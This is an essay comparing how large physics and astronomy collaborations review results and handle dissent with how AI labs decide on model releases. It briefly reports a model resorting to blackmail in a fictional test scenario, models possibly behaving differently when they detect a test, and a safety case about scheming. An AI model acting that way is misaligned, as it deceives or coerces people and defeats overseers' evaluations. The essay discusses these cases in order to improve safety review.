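# How large physics and astronomy collaborations handle internal dissent, and what AI labs could learn from it for safety decisions

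## What do a physics result and an AI safety claim have in common?

In physics and astronomy, scientists from many institutions form a collaboration to run each of the largest experiments and publish its results under a joint list of authors. Members often disagree about whether a result is sound enough to publish, and collaborations have developed procedures over several decades for handling these disagreements. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a comparable decision whenever they judge whether a new model is safe enough to release.

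### How a large collaboration works

ATLAS and CMS are the two biggest examples. Each runs a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. According to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, ATLAS has more than 5,500 members at over 170 institutions in 40 countries, and about 3,000 of them are scientific authors. CMS reports more than 6,000 members. In astronomy, the shared instrument can be a network of telescopes. The Event Horizon Telescope linked eight observatories in 2017 and has since grown to eleven (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023, *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*). It released the first picture of a black hole in April 2019.

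A spokesperson leads the collaboration's scientific work. In ATLAS, the collaboration board, made up of representatives of the member institutes, elects the spokesperson for a two-year term, renewable once. Collaboration boards also vote on rules and major decisions, with one vote per institute, according to slides from CERN. The slides describe a generally consensus-driven style in which management "can't dictate", working groups develop alternatives and propose the best one, and hard decisions wait for as long as the schedule allows.

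The joint author list matters a good deal for dissent. As Junk and Lyons (2020) point out in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, many papers from these experiments carry more than three thousand names, and everyone listed can review a paper before it goes out. Most of them did not work on the analysis, but their names are still on the result if it turns out to be wrong. Junk and Lyons suggest this is one reason for the field's caution.

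### Statistical error, systematic error and five sigma

Suppose a detector counts flashes of light, and known processes should produce 100 a month. Such counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the expected number, which is 10 in this case. In the first month the detector records 130. The surplus of 30 is three times the typical variation, or three standard errors, so physicists call it a three-sigma effect.

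The random scatter is a statistical error. It comes from limited data and shrinks relative to the total as data accumulate. Over four months the expected count is 400 and the scatter is 20, so the scatter falls from 10% of the total after one month to 5% after four. If the detector keeps recording 130 flashes a month, the surplus after four months is 120, or six sigma.

Now suppose that somebody miscalculated, and known processes really produce 130 flashes a month, so there is no new effect. The apparent significance still climbs from three sigma to six, and reaches nine after nine months, so more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. The wrong expected rate is a systematic error, a bias from the instrument or the method that more data of the same kind does not remove.

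Particle physicists require five sigma before they claim a discovery. If there is no new effect, random scatter produces a surplus that large about once in 3.5 million tries. This is often confused with the probability that a five-sigma discovery is wrong, which is a different quantity. The threshold is so strict because physicists make so many tries. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace this argument to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps in graphs every year, any of which might be mistaken for a new particle. At 100,000 a year, chance alone would produce several false discoveries a year with a four-sigma threshold, but only about one every 35 years with a five-sigma threshold.

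People are also bad at judging bumps by eye. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a computer program that mixed an experimenter's real graph with a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Physicists can now calculate part of this correction for each search. When ATLAS announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the surplus at one mass was 5.9 sigma, and allowing for the whole range of masses it had searched reduced that to 5.1. The five-sigma rule survives partly because nobody can calculate the correction for all the searches in the field together. Junk and Lyons add that three- and four-sigma effects have often vanished when more data came in, and that without a common threshold the group with the lowest standards would get the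 credit for discoveries. They concede that the exact number is arbitrary.

Five sigma protects much less against systematic error than against chance, so a collaboration still has to debate other explanations for a result that passes the threshold. An overlooked bias can produce a false discovery at any significance, as the flashes did. A known bias can also mislead analysts if they underestimate it. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) considers a result whose uncertainty is mostly systematic. It calculates that if the analysts underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, five sigma becomes 2.5, and the probability of such a surplus arising by chance increases by a factor of about 20,000.

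### How an AI lab decides on a release

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and the conditions for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new safeguards, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

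These documents change often. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.1. Publication is no longer purely voluntary. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a framework. It also requires transparency reports that cover risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

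The developer reports its tests and safety findings in a system card. According to Fortune (2025), the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages. It described a test set in a fictional company in which the model resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic launched the model with stricter safety protocols than any of its predecessors. Between the tests and the launch, a person or body inside the company weighs the findings and decides whether and how to release the model, though who decides varies from lab to lab.

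The decision rests on a safety claim, a statement that the model's risks are below a stated level or under adequate control. Safety claims are subject to both kinds of error. Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. They can say with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%, and another 300 failures would halve that limit. But repeating the test won't correct the error if the testers wrote poor instructions or the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Physicists face the same difficulty when an experiment finds nothing. Junk and Lyons explain that a null result counts as evidence only once the experimenters have shown that their search was sensitive enough to see the effect. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a similar commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate what the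 model can do.

"This model cannot do X" resembles the exclusion of a particle much more than the discovery of one, and physicists accept exclusions at 95% confidence, a lower standard than the five sigma they require for discoveries. Grosso and colleagues explain that the standard is lower because a wrong exclusion does little harm, since somebody will find the particle later. For an AI lab, wrongly ruling out a danger is the more serious mistake. AI labs therefore do not need a five-sigma rule. Requiring overwhelming proof before accepting that a model is dangerous would reverse the physicists' reasoning, because it would make the more serious mistake more likely.

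### The problem they share

Physics collaborations and AI labs both have to announce one conclusion based on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check, even when some of their own members doubt that conclusion.

Physics collaborations face strong pressure to reach a single conclusion. In *Governing Epistemology*, Peter Galison, a historian of science who has worked with the Event Horizon Telescope, contrasts collaborations with parliaments. A parliament can pass a tax by a narrow vote without harming the legitimacy of the state. But he argues that a collaboration that declared itself 52% in favour of the Higgs boson's existence and 48% against would have undone its own announcement. An AI lab can attach conditions to a release, but in the end it too either releases the model or holds it back.

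Junk and Lyons list the obstacles to outside checking in particle physics. A detector has many components that do not all work all the time, an analysis passes through a long chain of steps, and outsiders who reuse the data easily miss a calibration that an internal reviewer would have caught. In AI the obstacles are partly commercial. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that needed cryptographically secure computing to hide the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the evaluators and the test questions from Google. Outsiders can do more when a company publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which claimed that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. This allowed Barrett,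 Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) to review it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Even so, they thank a DeepMind researcher for clarifying the intended main claim before they started.

Some insiders at AI labs do doubt that their companies' models are safe. In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026) retells the report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, describing employees who were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products, or stop training more powerful models altogether.

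Physics has had at least one safety dispute of its own. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, critics feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and CERN had to judge the safety of its own machine. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, argues that the conditions for groupthink were present. CERN's leadership plainly preferred one answer, and the article reads a remark made with a laugh as a warning that dissent would be unwelcome. This is an outside lawyer's reading and does not show that CERN's safety assessment was wrong, but it suggests that physicists' habits of review may not automatically carry over when they judge the safety of their own project.

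### Three kinds of dissent

People who object to a conclusion may be objecting to quite different things, and a procedure that settles one kind of disagreement can be useless for another. The division below is provisional and does not come from the literature.

Dissent over evidence concerns whether the data support the claim, such as whether the analysts got the expected rate right in a physics result, or whether the testers of an AI model drew out everything it can do. People who disagree in this way can usually name a measurement that would change their minds.

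People can accept the same evidence, and agree that an action carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, yet disagree about whether to go ahead. Some physicists had feared that the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders, writing about the race to build advanced AI, could accept the test because the evidence against that outcome was overwhelming, but thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance would probably have been too high. The corresponding argument in physics is about how strict the threshold for claiming a discovery should be. A stricter threshold means fewer false discoveries but more delay. Junk and Lyons think a five-sigma threshold suits particle physics better than drug trials, because facts about particles stay true while physicists collect more data, but patients suffer while they wait.

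Dissent over policy or values is about what the group should be doing at all. An employee might agree that a model is well tested and low-risk but still object to its intended customers. Astronomers have faced this kind of dispute over where to build telescopes. Local communities have protested against the Thirty Meter Telescope in Hawai'i, partly for religious and environmental reasons, and no analysis of telescope data could resolve their objections. Galison and colleagues warn that consensus may be impossible when a collaboration's members hold different values.

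Physicists built their procedures mainly for dissent over evidence. For example, the statistics committees that Junk and Lyons describe mostly discuss which systematic uncertainties an analysis has and how to include them in the result. Dissent over risk seldom reaches these committees, because the field has already agreed on five sigma for everyone. The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are also an attempt to settle such disputes in advance, but phrases such as "meaningful help" leave far more room for argument than a number does.

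Five procedures are candidates for transfer to AI labs:

- Internal review: members outside the analysis team examine a result before the whole collaboration sees it for approval.
- Blinding and separate teams: analysts fix their method before they see the result, or several teams work without knowing what the others have found.
- Blind injection: a few people secretly add a fake signal to real data to test the analysts and reviewers, as happened in the gravitational-wave search that Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* recounts.
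- Refusal to sign: members who disagree take their names off the paper.
- Minority report: members who disagree publish a signed statement beside the majority's conclusion.

### Earlier comparisons

Very little earlier work makes this comparison, and there appears to be no full study of what AI labs could learn from how physics collaborations handle dissent. Writers who use physics as a model for AI usually focus on organisation and funding. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for instance, discusses a joint safety research project along the lines of CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, with large computing resources and access to companies' models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) does touch on dissent, but its reference list cites an example from diplomacy, the Dissent Channel, through which US State Department employees can object to policy.

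Physicists' methods have attracted slightly more interest than their institutions. In MLOps Community's *Where's Your Pre-registration* (2025), a former physicist urges AI labs to define success before they start testing, as physicists did in the search for the Higgs boson. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses blind analysis and injected signals, comes closest to an actual trial of these methods. An AI agent develops a physics analysis on public simulated data, and the testers then run that analysis on sealed data sets in which they have planted the true answers. The agent does well if it recovers those answers within its stated uncertainty. The benchmark measures whether AI agents can do physics reliably, not whether a lab's reviewers would notice a flaw in a safety claim.

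## Who decides that a collaboration's result is ready to publish?

Internal review is the most routine of the five procedures. Every paper from a large physics collaboration goes through it, and members who doubt a result normally say so there first. The details vary, but generally a small team does the analysis, a committee of colleagues examines it, the other members can comment, and an official or committee gives final approval.

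### A paper's path through CMS

A 2011 account by CMS sets out the steps from proposal to journal publication. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows one paper through much the same steps in 2020. The physicist Hannsjörg Weber and his colleagues were looking for collisions that produce three W or Z bosons at once, the massive particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Nobody had seen such a collision before.

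An analysis starts with a proposal to one of the working groups, which cover subjects such as the Higgs boson or the top quark. The group's coordinators, called conveners, decide whether it goes ahead, so they are the first people who can stop a paper. Accepted topics go into a database where any CMS member can see who is working on what and ask to join. Weber's team learned that a group at Northwestern University was interested in the same physics, and the two groups did the analysis together. This saved effort, but it also gave CMS one analysis where it might have had two independent ones.

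The authors report to the working group as they work. When the conveners are satisfied with the progress, they call a pre-approval meeting, and the authors must make the analysis available to all members at least a week beforehand. Any member can question them, and according to the CMS account the discussion "can sometimes get very heated". By this point the physics coordinator and the chair of the publications committee have appointed an internal review committee, typically of three people, which takes over responsibility for the analysis from the working group after the meeting. This is useful because the conveners have spent months guiding the work and may find it hard to judge it afresh.

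The authors must answer every question from the meeting and the review committee before giving their approval talk. CMS announces the talk two weeks ahead and freezes the documents so everyone discusses the same version. The physics coordinator listens to the questions and answers and considers whether any point needs more scrutiny. The review committee then either approves the analysis or asks for more work. An objector can therefore expect an answer, but the committee decides whether it is good enough.

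Every member of the collaboration then receives a message inviting comments on the draft. People who left CMS within the past year can comment too, because their names still go on the paper. Weber's team had prepared carefully for the experts' questions and dealt with them quickly. But comments from colleagues who did not specialise in this kind of physics showed that readers could misinterpret the results in a way the team had not considered. The team replied to every comment and reworked the paper, which took another month.

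Finally, the authors, the review committee and others go through the whole text together at a "Final Reading". If the publications committee approves the paper, CMS sends it to a journal, where anonymous referees review it like any other paper.

### ATLAS gives the last word to its spokesperson

*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the ATLAS procedure, which differs from that of CMS in a few ways that matter for dissent. ATLAS sets up its internal review committee, called an Editorial Board, at the start of the project. The board supports the review throughout and decides whether the analysis is worth publishing in the proposed form, so it has an explicit power to stop a paper.

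The draft then goes to the whole collaboration twice. After the first circulation, there is a meeting to discuss comments from members and the Editorial Board. After the second, the text is closed to further editing at another meeting. The chair of the publications committee signs off on the paper, and the spokesperson or a delegate reviews it a final time before submission. When the journal's referees respond, the authors and the Editorial Board formally answer each of the referees' questions.

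The spokesperson is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of everything ATLAS publishes and can therefore stop any paper, but only during a limited term of office. The publications committee's leadership changes even faster. *New position* (2023), an announcement by the Spanish physics institute IFAE, describes an appointment of one year as deputy chair followed by one year as chair. The chair applies the publication policy and also drafts it, but cannot change it without the collaboration board's approval.

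### How ALICE and LIGO handle comments

ALICE, a third experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, mainly studies collisions between heavy nuclei. The ALICE (2019) policy is unusually explicit about replies to members. ALICE's internal review committee includes experts and non-experts on the topic. After the committee and the Editorial Board (in ALICE, a standing body that oversees all papers) approve a draft, the whole collaboration has ten working days to comment. The Editorial Board also asks up to five member institutes for detailed comments, so the review does not depend entirely on volunteers.

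The authors then write a new draft and replies to the earlier comments. Members of the collaboration get at least five more working days, mainly to check that the authors have dealt with those comments, although they can still raise a serious new problem. CERN, the host laboratory, must also approve the paper before submission.

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration analyses data from detectors of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time, and publishes many of its results jointly with the Virgo collaboration in Europe and KAGRA in Japan. It had a separate procedure for a first detection. For an ordinary paper by the full collaboration, its rules require three circulations of at least a week each (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, 2023). The first draft can lack text and results, because it is meant to let members comment on the paper's scope before the authors have put too much work into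 it. The second has complete results and comes with a presentation to the collaboration. The third goes out after approval by the collaboration's Management Team, when members should report only serious errors or mistakes in the author list.

LIGO also separates two jobs that other collaborations tend to combine. One set of reviewers checks the code and the numbers, while the Editorial Board checks the presentation, including whether the abstract and conclusions give the right emphasis. This makes the board responsible for noticing when a paper has correct numbers but claims too much.

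The Editorial Board grades its comments with four phrases: "we suggest", "we recommend", "we urge" and "we insist". Its members should discuss a comment before using either of the two strongest. The scale makes it harder for the authors to mistake a serious objection for a matter of taste. The rules do not specify what happens if the authors ignore an "insist", but ignoring one would be risky because the board must confirm that it is satisfied with the presentation before the Management Team considers the paper.

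LIGO's rules also cover how disagreements are recorded. If someone privately asks the authors for a significant change, the request must go into a shared list of issues, with "no back-door channels for certain collaboration members". When comments conflict, the authors try to settle the matter, for example by inviting the people concerned to a meeting, and record a summary. If that fails, the working group's chairs help to resolve it, and the resolution goes into the same list. Other members can then see both the objection and how it was resolved. LIGO still marked this part of the rules as a draft in 2023, although the text came almost word for word from an existing internal page.

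| Collaboration | Who reviews | Who gives final approval | How it settles disputes | How a name leaves the author list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Editorial Board; all members, twice | Publications committee chair, then spokesperson | Editorial Board decides whether to publish and may consult the publications committee chair; spokesperson has the last word | All members sign by default; names stay for one year after a member leaves ATLAS |
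| CMS | Working group; internal review committee; all signatories | Review committee for the physics; publications committee for the finished paper | Physics coordinator considers which points need more scrutiny; review committee approves or asks for more work | Names stay for one year after a member leaves CMS; a team leader can opt out a newly eligible author |
| ALICE | Analysis reviewers; internal review committee; Editorial Board; all members, twice | Editorial Board, then CERN | Spokesperson is the final arbiter | Any author can remove their name from a particular paper |
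| LIGO Scientific Collaboration | Results reviewers; Editorial Board; all members, three times | Management Team, plus Virgo and KAGRA for joint papers | Chairs first, then spokesperson and Management Team | Authors can opt out during the final one-week circulation |

As the last column shows, a signature reveals little about what a member thinks of a paper. According to CMS's *Authorship*, members automatically become authors after a year in the collaboration and several months of service work, provided their institute has paid any required share of the running costs. A missing name can reveal just as little. Under the older policy of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2018), members could leave their names off a paper, but the collaboration would treat this as disagreement only if they gave that as the reason.

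### Does anyone have a veto?

An ordinary member of these collaborations can comment on a paper but has no formal power to stop it. Committees and a few office-holders have that power, and the office-holders keep it only while in office. Conveners at CMS can turn down a proposal, and the ATLAS spokesperson can refuse to sign off a finished paper. The ALICE spokesperson settles every dispute that arises during the publication process.

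LIGO comes closest to giving a veto to people lower in the hierarchy. Its draft rules require every member of the team that checks the results to sign off explicitly. A single reviewer could therefore hold up a paper by refusing, at least for a time, although the working group's chairs give the final sign-off. If they could not agree, the case would presumably follow the usual route from the chairs to the division head and then to the spokesperson, who decides after discussing it with the Management Team.

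The Management Team normally works by consensus, which its rules define as each member either agreeing or being "willing to set aside their points of disagreement". If any member does neither, the team decides by simple majority vote, so one member cannot block a decision.

LIGO does let a single person block a paper in one case. If a few members want to publish new observations based on unreleased data under only their own names, they need the unanimous support of the chairs of the observational science division and of the relevant working groups, and then the approval of the spokesperson. This veto protects the collaboration against a small group of its members, but it doesn't help a small group that thinks the collaboration is about to publish a mistake.

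A member who loses an argument can also appeal to the institutes through the collaboration board. At CMS, the board usually decides a matter after another committee has discussed it and made a recommendation. Under the constitution of CMS (2015), the board also elects the spokesperson, as the ATLAS board does. So in principle, a dissenter could persuade enough institutes to overrule the leadership or eventually replace it. But the CMS board meets only six times a year, and it seems better suited to changing the rules than to settling an argument about one paper.

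Collaborations have much more power to stop their members from publishing than members have to stop the collaboration, because the collaboration controls the data. In 2020, ATLAS did not allow papers signed by only some of its members to use its data or simulations. ALICE does not allow its members to use its unpublished data in their own papers. A member who has done a rival analysis and lost the internal argument may therefore have no legitimate way to show it to anyone outside the collaboration.

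LIGO is more permissive. Once the data are public, members can publish their own papers, which may contradict the collaboration's conclusions if they rest on new information or a new analysis. LIGO must first have the chance to review what they write about its measurements, and members may not publish ahead of a paper that the collaboration has planned. In May 2023, for example, the chairs of one working group advised LIGO members against co-authoring any paper that used LIGO's public information to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, and came out before the collaboration's own paper.

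### What review costs

The most obvious drawback of review is the time it takes. In ALICE's schedule, the Editorial Board's check, the two rounds of comments and CERN's approval add up to about five weeks, not counting the time authors need to revise the draft and write their replies. LIGO's three circulations and the week its Management Team has to respond add up to about four weeks. Real papers take longer. Weber's team spent four months on review after seeing its result, at the end of a three-year project.

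These delays fall most heavily on young physicists, who often have short contracts. After a survey by the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), a group of European physics committees that included ECFA examined how individuals gain recognition in large collaborations. The group asked the collaborations whether analysis reviews sometimes outlast the contracts of the people who did the work. In its reply, *JENAS* (2020), ATLAS conceded that approving an analysis and writing it up "can be a long and sometimes painful process" that may continue after a student or postdoc has left. The admission carries some weight because ATLAS had reason to defend its own procedure.

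ATLAS also conceded that approval can take especially long when a team proposes an unusual method, and that this "may discourage work in innovative methods and curb creativity". Weber had a similar experience at CMS, where members can use the existing tools freely but a team that builds its own has to do extra work to get them through quality control. Some of this caution is sensible, since reviewers have more reason to trust a method that many people have used, but it also puts dissenters at a disadvantage. Somebody who suspects that the standard method is flawed will usually need a different method to show it, and that analysis will face the slower review.

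Collaborations can limit the harm from the delay. ATLAS encourages shorter papers and can release an intermediate result as a conference note, so that young physicists have something to show employers. Its students can include their own unpublished results in their theses. LIGO allows this too, but a thesis that has not gone through review must carry a disclaimer, and nobody may use a thesis to announce a new detection before the collaboration does. In 2019 ATLAS set up a group to consider letting small teams publish technical papers based on its simulations under their own names. After four months the group advised against it, fearing that disputes over who should sign would damage cooperation.

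Junior members may also risk more by objecting. The conveners of ATLAS working groups choose the contact people and editors for each paper, and those roles matter to a young physicist looking for a job. In a survey by the collaboration's Early Career Scientists Board, members were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elections, but less so with that of appointed positions, such as subgroup leader. A junior member who challenges a convener's favourite analysis may therefore be challenging someone who can affect their career. ATLAS does not report that anyone has suffered for this, but the system makes junior members depend on conveners. Junior members can raise concerns through regular meetings between the Early Career Scientists Board and management, "open mic" sessions and an online box for ideas, but these seem to deal mostly with policy and working conditions, not with whether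 a particular result is correct.

Review by thousands of people is also less thorough than it sounds. CMS published its 899th paper, an earlier version of the search by Weber's team, in March 2019 and submitted its 1,000th in June 2020. That is more than six papers a month, too many for most members to study. Collaborations therefore ask particular institutes to read particular drafts. CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews* explains how CERN's CMS team handles these requests, which arrive every four to six weeks. Two volunteers collect comments from their colleagues, present the draft at a group meeting and write up the review. The team found that the discussion got more people involved and improved the feedback.

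Under the CERN procedure, reviewers concentrate on the analysis and its presentation rather than on small corrections, such as a missing comma, because authors already receive "tons" of these, many of which overlap or contradict each other. Requiring a reply to every comment protects dissenters, but when most comments are about wording, replying takes up time that authors could spend on more serious objections.

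The same procedure advises reviewers to write "have we considered" instead of "have you considered", and to call a mistake "incorrect" instead of "wrong". This softer wording probably makes criticism easier to accept among colleagues who review each other's papers. It could also make a serious objection sound minor, a problem that LIGO's four grades of comment address. Under the CERN guidelines, reviewers should explain any real error at greater length, which partly guards against this.

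It is harder to measure what collaborations get in return. CMS claimed in 2011 that its scrutiny was thorough enough that no journal rejected its papers, and that most appeared without major changes. This suggests that internal review is at least as demanding as a journal's. But journal referees face the same obstacles as other outsiders, so they could easily miss the same mistakes. Weber's paper is better evidence, because colleagues found the misleading interpretation before publication and the authors fixed it. Still, it is one case, and the problem was in the presentation.

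The share of papers that internal review substantially changed or stopped would be a more informative figure. Collaborations keep some of the records needed to calculate it. LIGO has a category for unfinished papers that nobody is working on any more, and ALICE's Editorial Board tracks delayed papers. But somebody would still have to separate the papers that review stopped from those that their authors abandoned.

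### The author-list dispute of 2022–23

Papers can also be delayed after passing scientific review. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 started an argument within the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider about how to list Russian and Belarusian institutes on papers. Some members did not want their names to appear beside institutes whose governments were waging or supporting the war. Others did not want to punish colleagues who had worked on the experiments for years. While the argument continued, the collaborations kept posting results online as preprints, without the usual lists of names, but held back papers from journals.

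This was a dispute over values, and the objectors could delay publication without a formal veto. The collaborations' papers carry everyone's name, so a disagreement about the author list affected every paper. The delay did more harm to young physicists applying for jobs, who have more use for a journal publication than professors do.

The solution was neutral wording. In March 2023, COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment that does not use the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), passed such a proposal with 19 votes in favour and three abstentions. Its papers would replace the names of Russian institutes with the phrase "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Russian authors would still appear by name, with an ORCID number, a permanent identifier for researchers, so that readers could identify them. The journal's editor would receive the full list of institutes in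 confidence. The large LHC experiments adopted similar wording.

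## Why do physicists hide results from themselves and keep teams apart?

By the time reviewers see an analysis, the analysts have made hundreds of small choices, such as which data to discard, how to calibrate the detector and when to stop looking for mistakes. If the analysts can see how each choice changes the result, their expectations can influence it even when everyone is honest.

Suppose a team expects to measure 100 and gets 108. It looks for mistakes and finds one, and correcting it brings the result down to 104. It keeps looking and corrects another, which brings the result to 101. That is close to what the team expected, so it stops looking and publishes. Both corrections were right, but the team may have missed other mistakes that had made the result too low. If the first result had been 100, the team might not have found any mistakes.

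In a blinded analysis, physicists hide the result, or part of the data, from themselves until they have fixed their method. This differs from the double-blind AI evaluation pilot, in which the two sides hid information from each other. Some collaborations also keep teams apart so that one team's answer does not influence what another team expects to find.

### Evidence that expectations affect measurements

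Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* collects cases in which physicists found what they expected to find. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected the systematic errors that made their value too high and left the ones that made it too low.

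Comparisons of many measurements also suggest that experimenters' expectations can bias their results. Twice, published values for the speed of light clustered around one figure for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Experimenters who used similar equipment could have shared a systematic error, so the jumps do not prove that expectations were to blame.

A ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, provides a better test, because experimenters knew that it should equal exactly one if all the calibrations were right. Given their error bars, the published results had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling as close to one as they did. The researchers who noticed the pattern found that experimenters had understated their errors for the other constants in the study, which makes it less likely that overstated errors explain the close agreement.

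Jeng's cases are still a selected set, which physicists remember because the expected answer turned out to be wrong or the measurements agreed too closely. *Not Normal* (2016), a broader comparison, found that physics measurements published around the same time are more likely to agree, but found no such pattern in medicine. This fits the idea that physicists follow recent results, though experiments from the same period also tend to share methods, which could also explain the agreement.

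Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, compared 637 measurements of 12 quantities, published between 1990 and 2010, with the values from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the oldest light in the universe. Of the 28 measurements since 2003 of the amount of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, only two were more than one error bar away from the WMAP value. If the error bars were accurate, there should have been about nine. If the measurements were also independent, the chance of a count as low as two would be less than 1 in 400.

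This evidence has several limitations. The measurements were not fully independent, since some papers combined new data with old. Croft and Dailey searched only abstracts and estimate that they missed about 40% of published values. They also took the WMAP values as correct. They acknowledge that the astronomers may have overestimated their errors, especially those who measured distances with exploding stars (supernovae).

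Another of their tests exaggerates the clustering. They averaged how far the measurements were from the WMAP values, in units of the error bars, and assumed that accurate error bars would give an average of one. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average is actually about 0.8. They therefore count one group of supernova measurements as suspiciously close at 0.77, which is almost exactly the value they should have expected. Another group, at 0.5, does look too close. The count of two out of 28 does not depend on this assumption, so it remains the best evidence in the study.

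There is much less evidence that blinding solves the problem. The nearest thing to a direct test in Jeng's survey is a single case, a search for free quarks. Quarks carry a third or two thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists otherwise find them only inside larger particles. William Fairbank's group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small metal spheres, which agreed very closely with the theory, but other experimenters found no free quarks. The group then added a random number to its original data and repeated the calculations without knowing what the number was. After removing it, the group got charges of 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory.

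### Ways to hide a result

The simplest method is a hidden offset. A computer adds a secret number, d, to the true result, x, so the analysts see only x + d. Suppose they expect 100. Method A really gives 103, method B really gives 106, and d is −7. The analysts see 96 for A and 99 for B. They can tell that the methods differ by 3, because d cancels out:

(x_B + d) − (x_A + d) = x_B − x_A

Physicists can hide a result from themselves by adding the same secret number to the answer from every method they are comparing. The differences between the answers stay the same, so they can investigate why the methods disagree, but they can't tell which one gives the expected answer. If they expect 100, the method that looks closer to 100 on the screen may really be further from it. They subtract the secret number after they have settled on a method. *A blinded determination of H0 from low-redshift Type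 Ia supernovae* (2017) used this approach to measure the Hubble constant.

The offset needs a wide enough range. If the analysts knew that d was never larger than 2 in either direction, they could tell from a displayed value of 96 that the true result was below 100.

A hidden offset also changes how members argue. Suppose a thermometer failed during part of an experiment, and leaving out the affected weeks raises the result by 4. If everyone can see the result, they know which side is defending the expected answer, and each side can suspect the other's motives. With a hidden offset, they still know that leaving out those weeks raises the result by 4, but not whether that moves it towards or away from the expected value, so they have to argue about the thermometer. The majority can't use the answer to dismiss an objection, nor can a dissenter use it to reject a method.

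*Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) justifies hiding results and separating teams on the principle that the value of a measurement contains no information about whether it is correct. This goes a little too far, because physicists were right to suspect a mistake when a six-sigma result implied that neutrinos travelled faster than light, given how implausible that was. Blinding postpones such suspicion until after the analysts have chosen their method.

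Analysts can still check their uncertainties and models while the results are hidden. *Two accurate time-delay distances from strong lensing* (2012) describes a team that plotted every result relative to that result's median. A distance appeared as zero, plus 130 or minus 120 million parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), so the team could check the size and shape of the uncertainty without learning the distance. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017) describes how the survey, which maps galaxies to study the universe's expansion, shifted its results and left labels off its graphs until it had finalized its method. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), the team shifted each main result by a random amount of up to five times its uncertainty. It left visible the measure of how well the model fitted the data, so analysts could notice a poor fit without knowing the main results.

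An offset is less useful when the question is whether something exists at all. Physicists searching for a new particle can instead hide the data where it would appear. Suppose they expect it to show up as extra collisions with a mass between 120 and 130 units. They hide those collisions and look at the neighbouring ranges, which contain 60 collisions on one side and 40 on the other. From these they predict that known processes should produce about 50 in the hidden range. They also fix the rules for which collisions to keep before they open the range and count. If they had watched the count from the start, they could have adjusted the rules until a surplus appeared, or until an unwelcome one went away. The disadvantage is that they can't notice a fault that affects only the hidden range.

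Collaborations can also use fake data. Astronomers working with Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a telescope in Hawai'i, measure how the gravity of matter distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. In *HSC Year 1 cosmology results with the minimal bias method* (2021), the analysts ran the entire analysis on three catalogues of galaxy shapes, one true and two fake, without knowing which was true. This kept them from steering the real result towards the expected answer, but they had to do the analysis three times. LIGO's blind injections also rely on fake data.

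### Muon g-2: a clock with a secret setting

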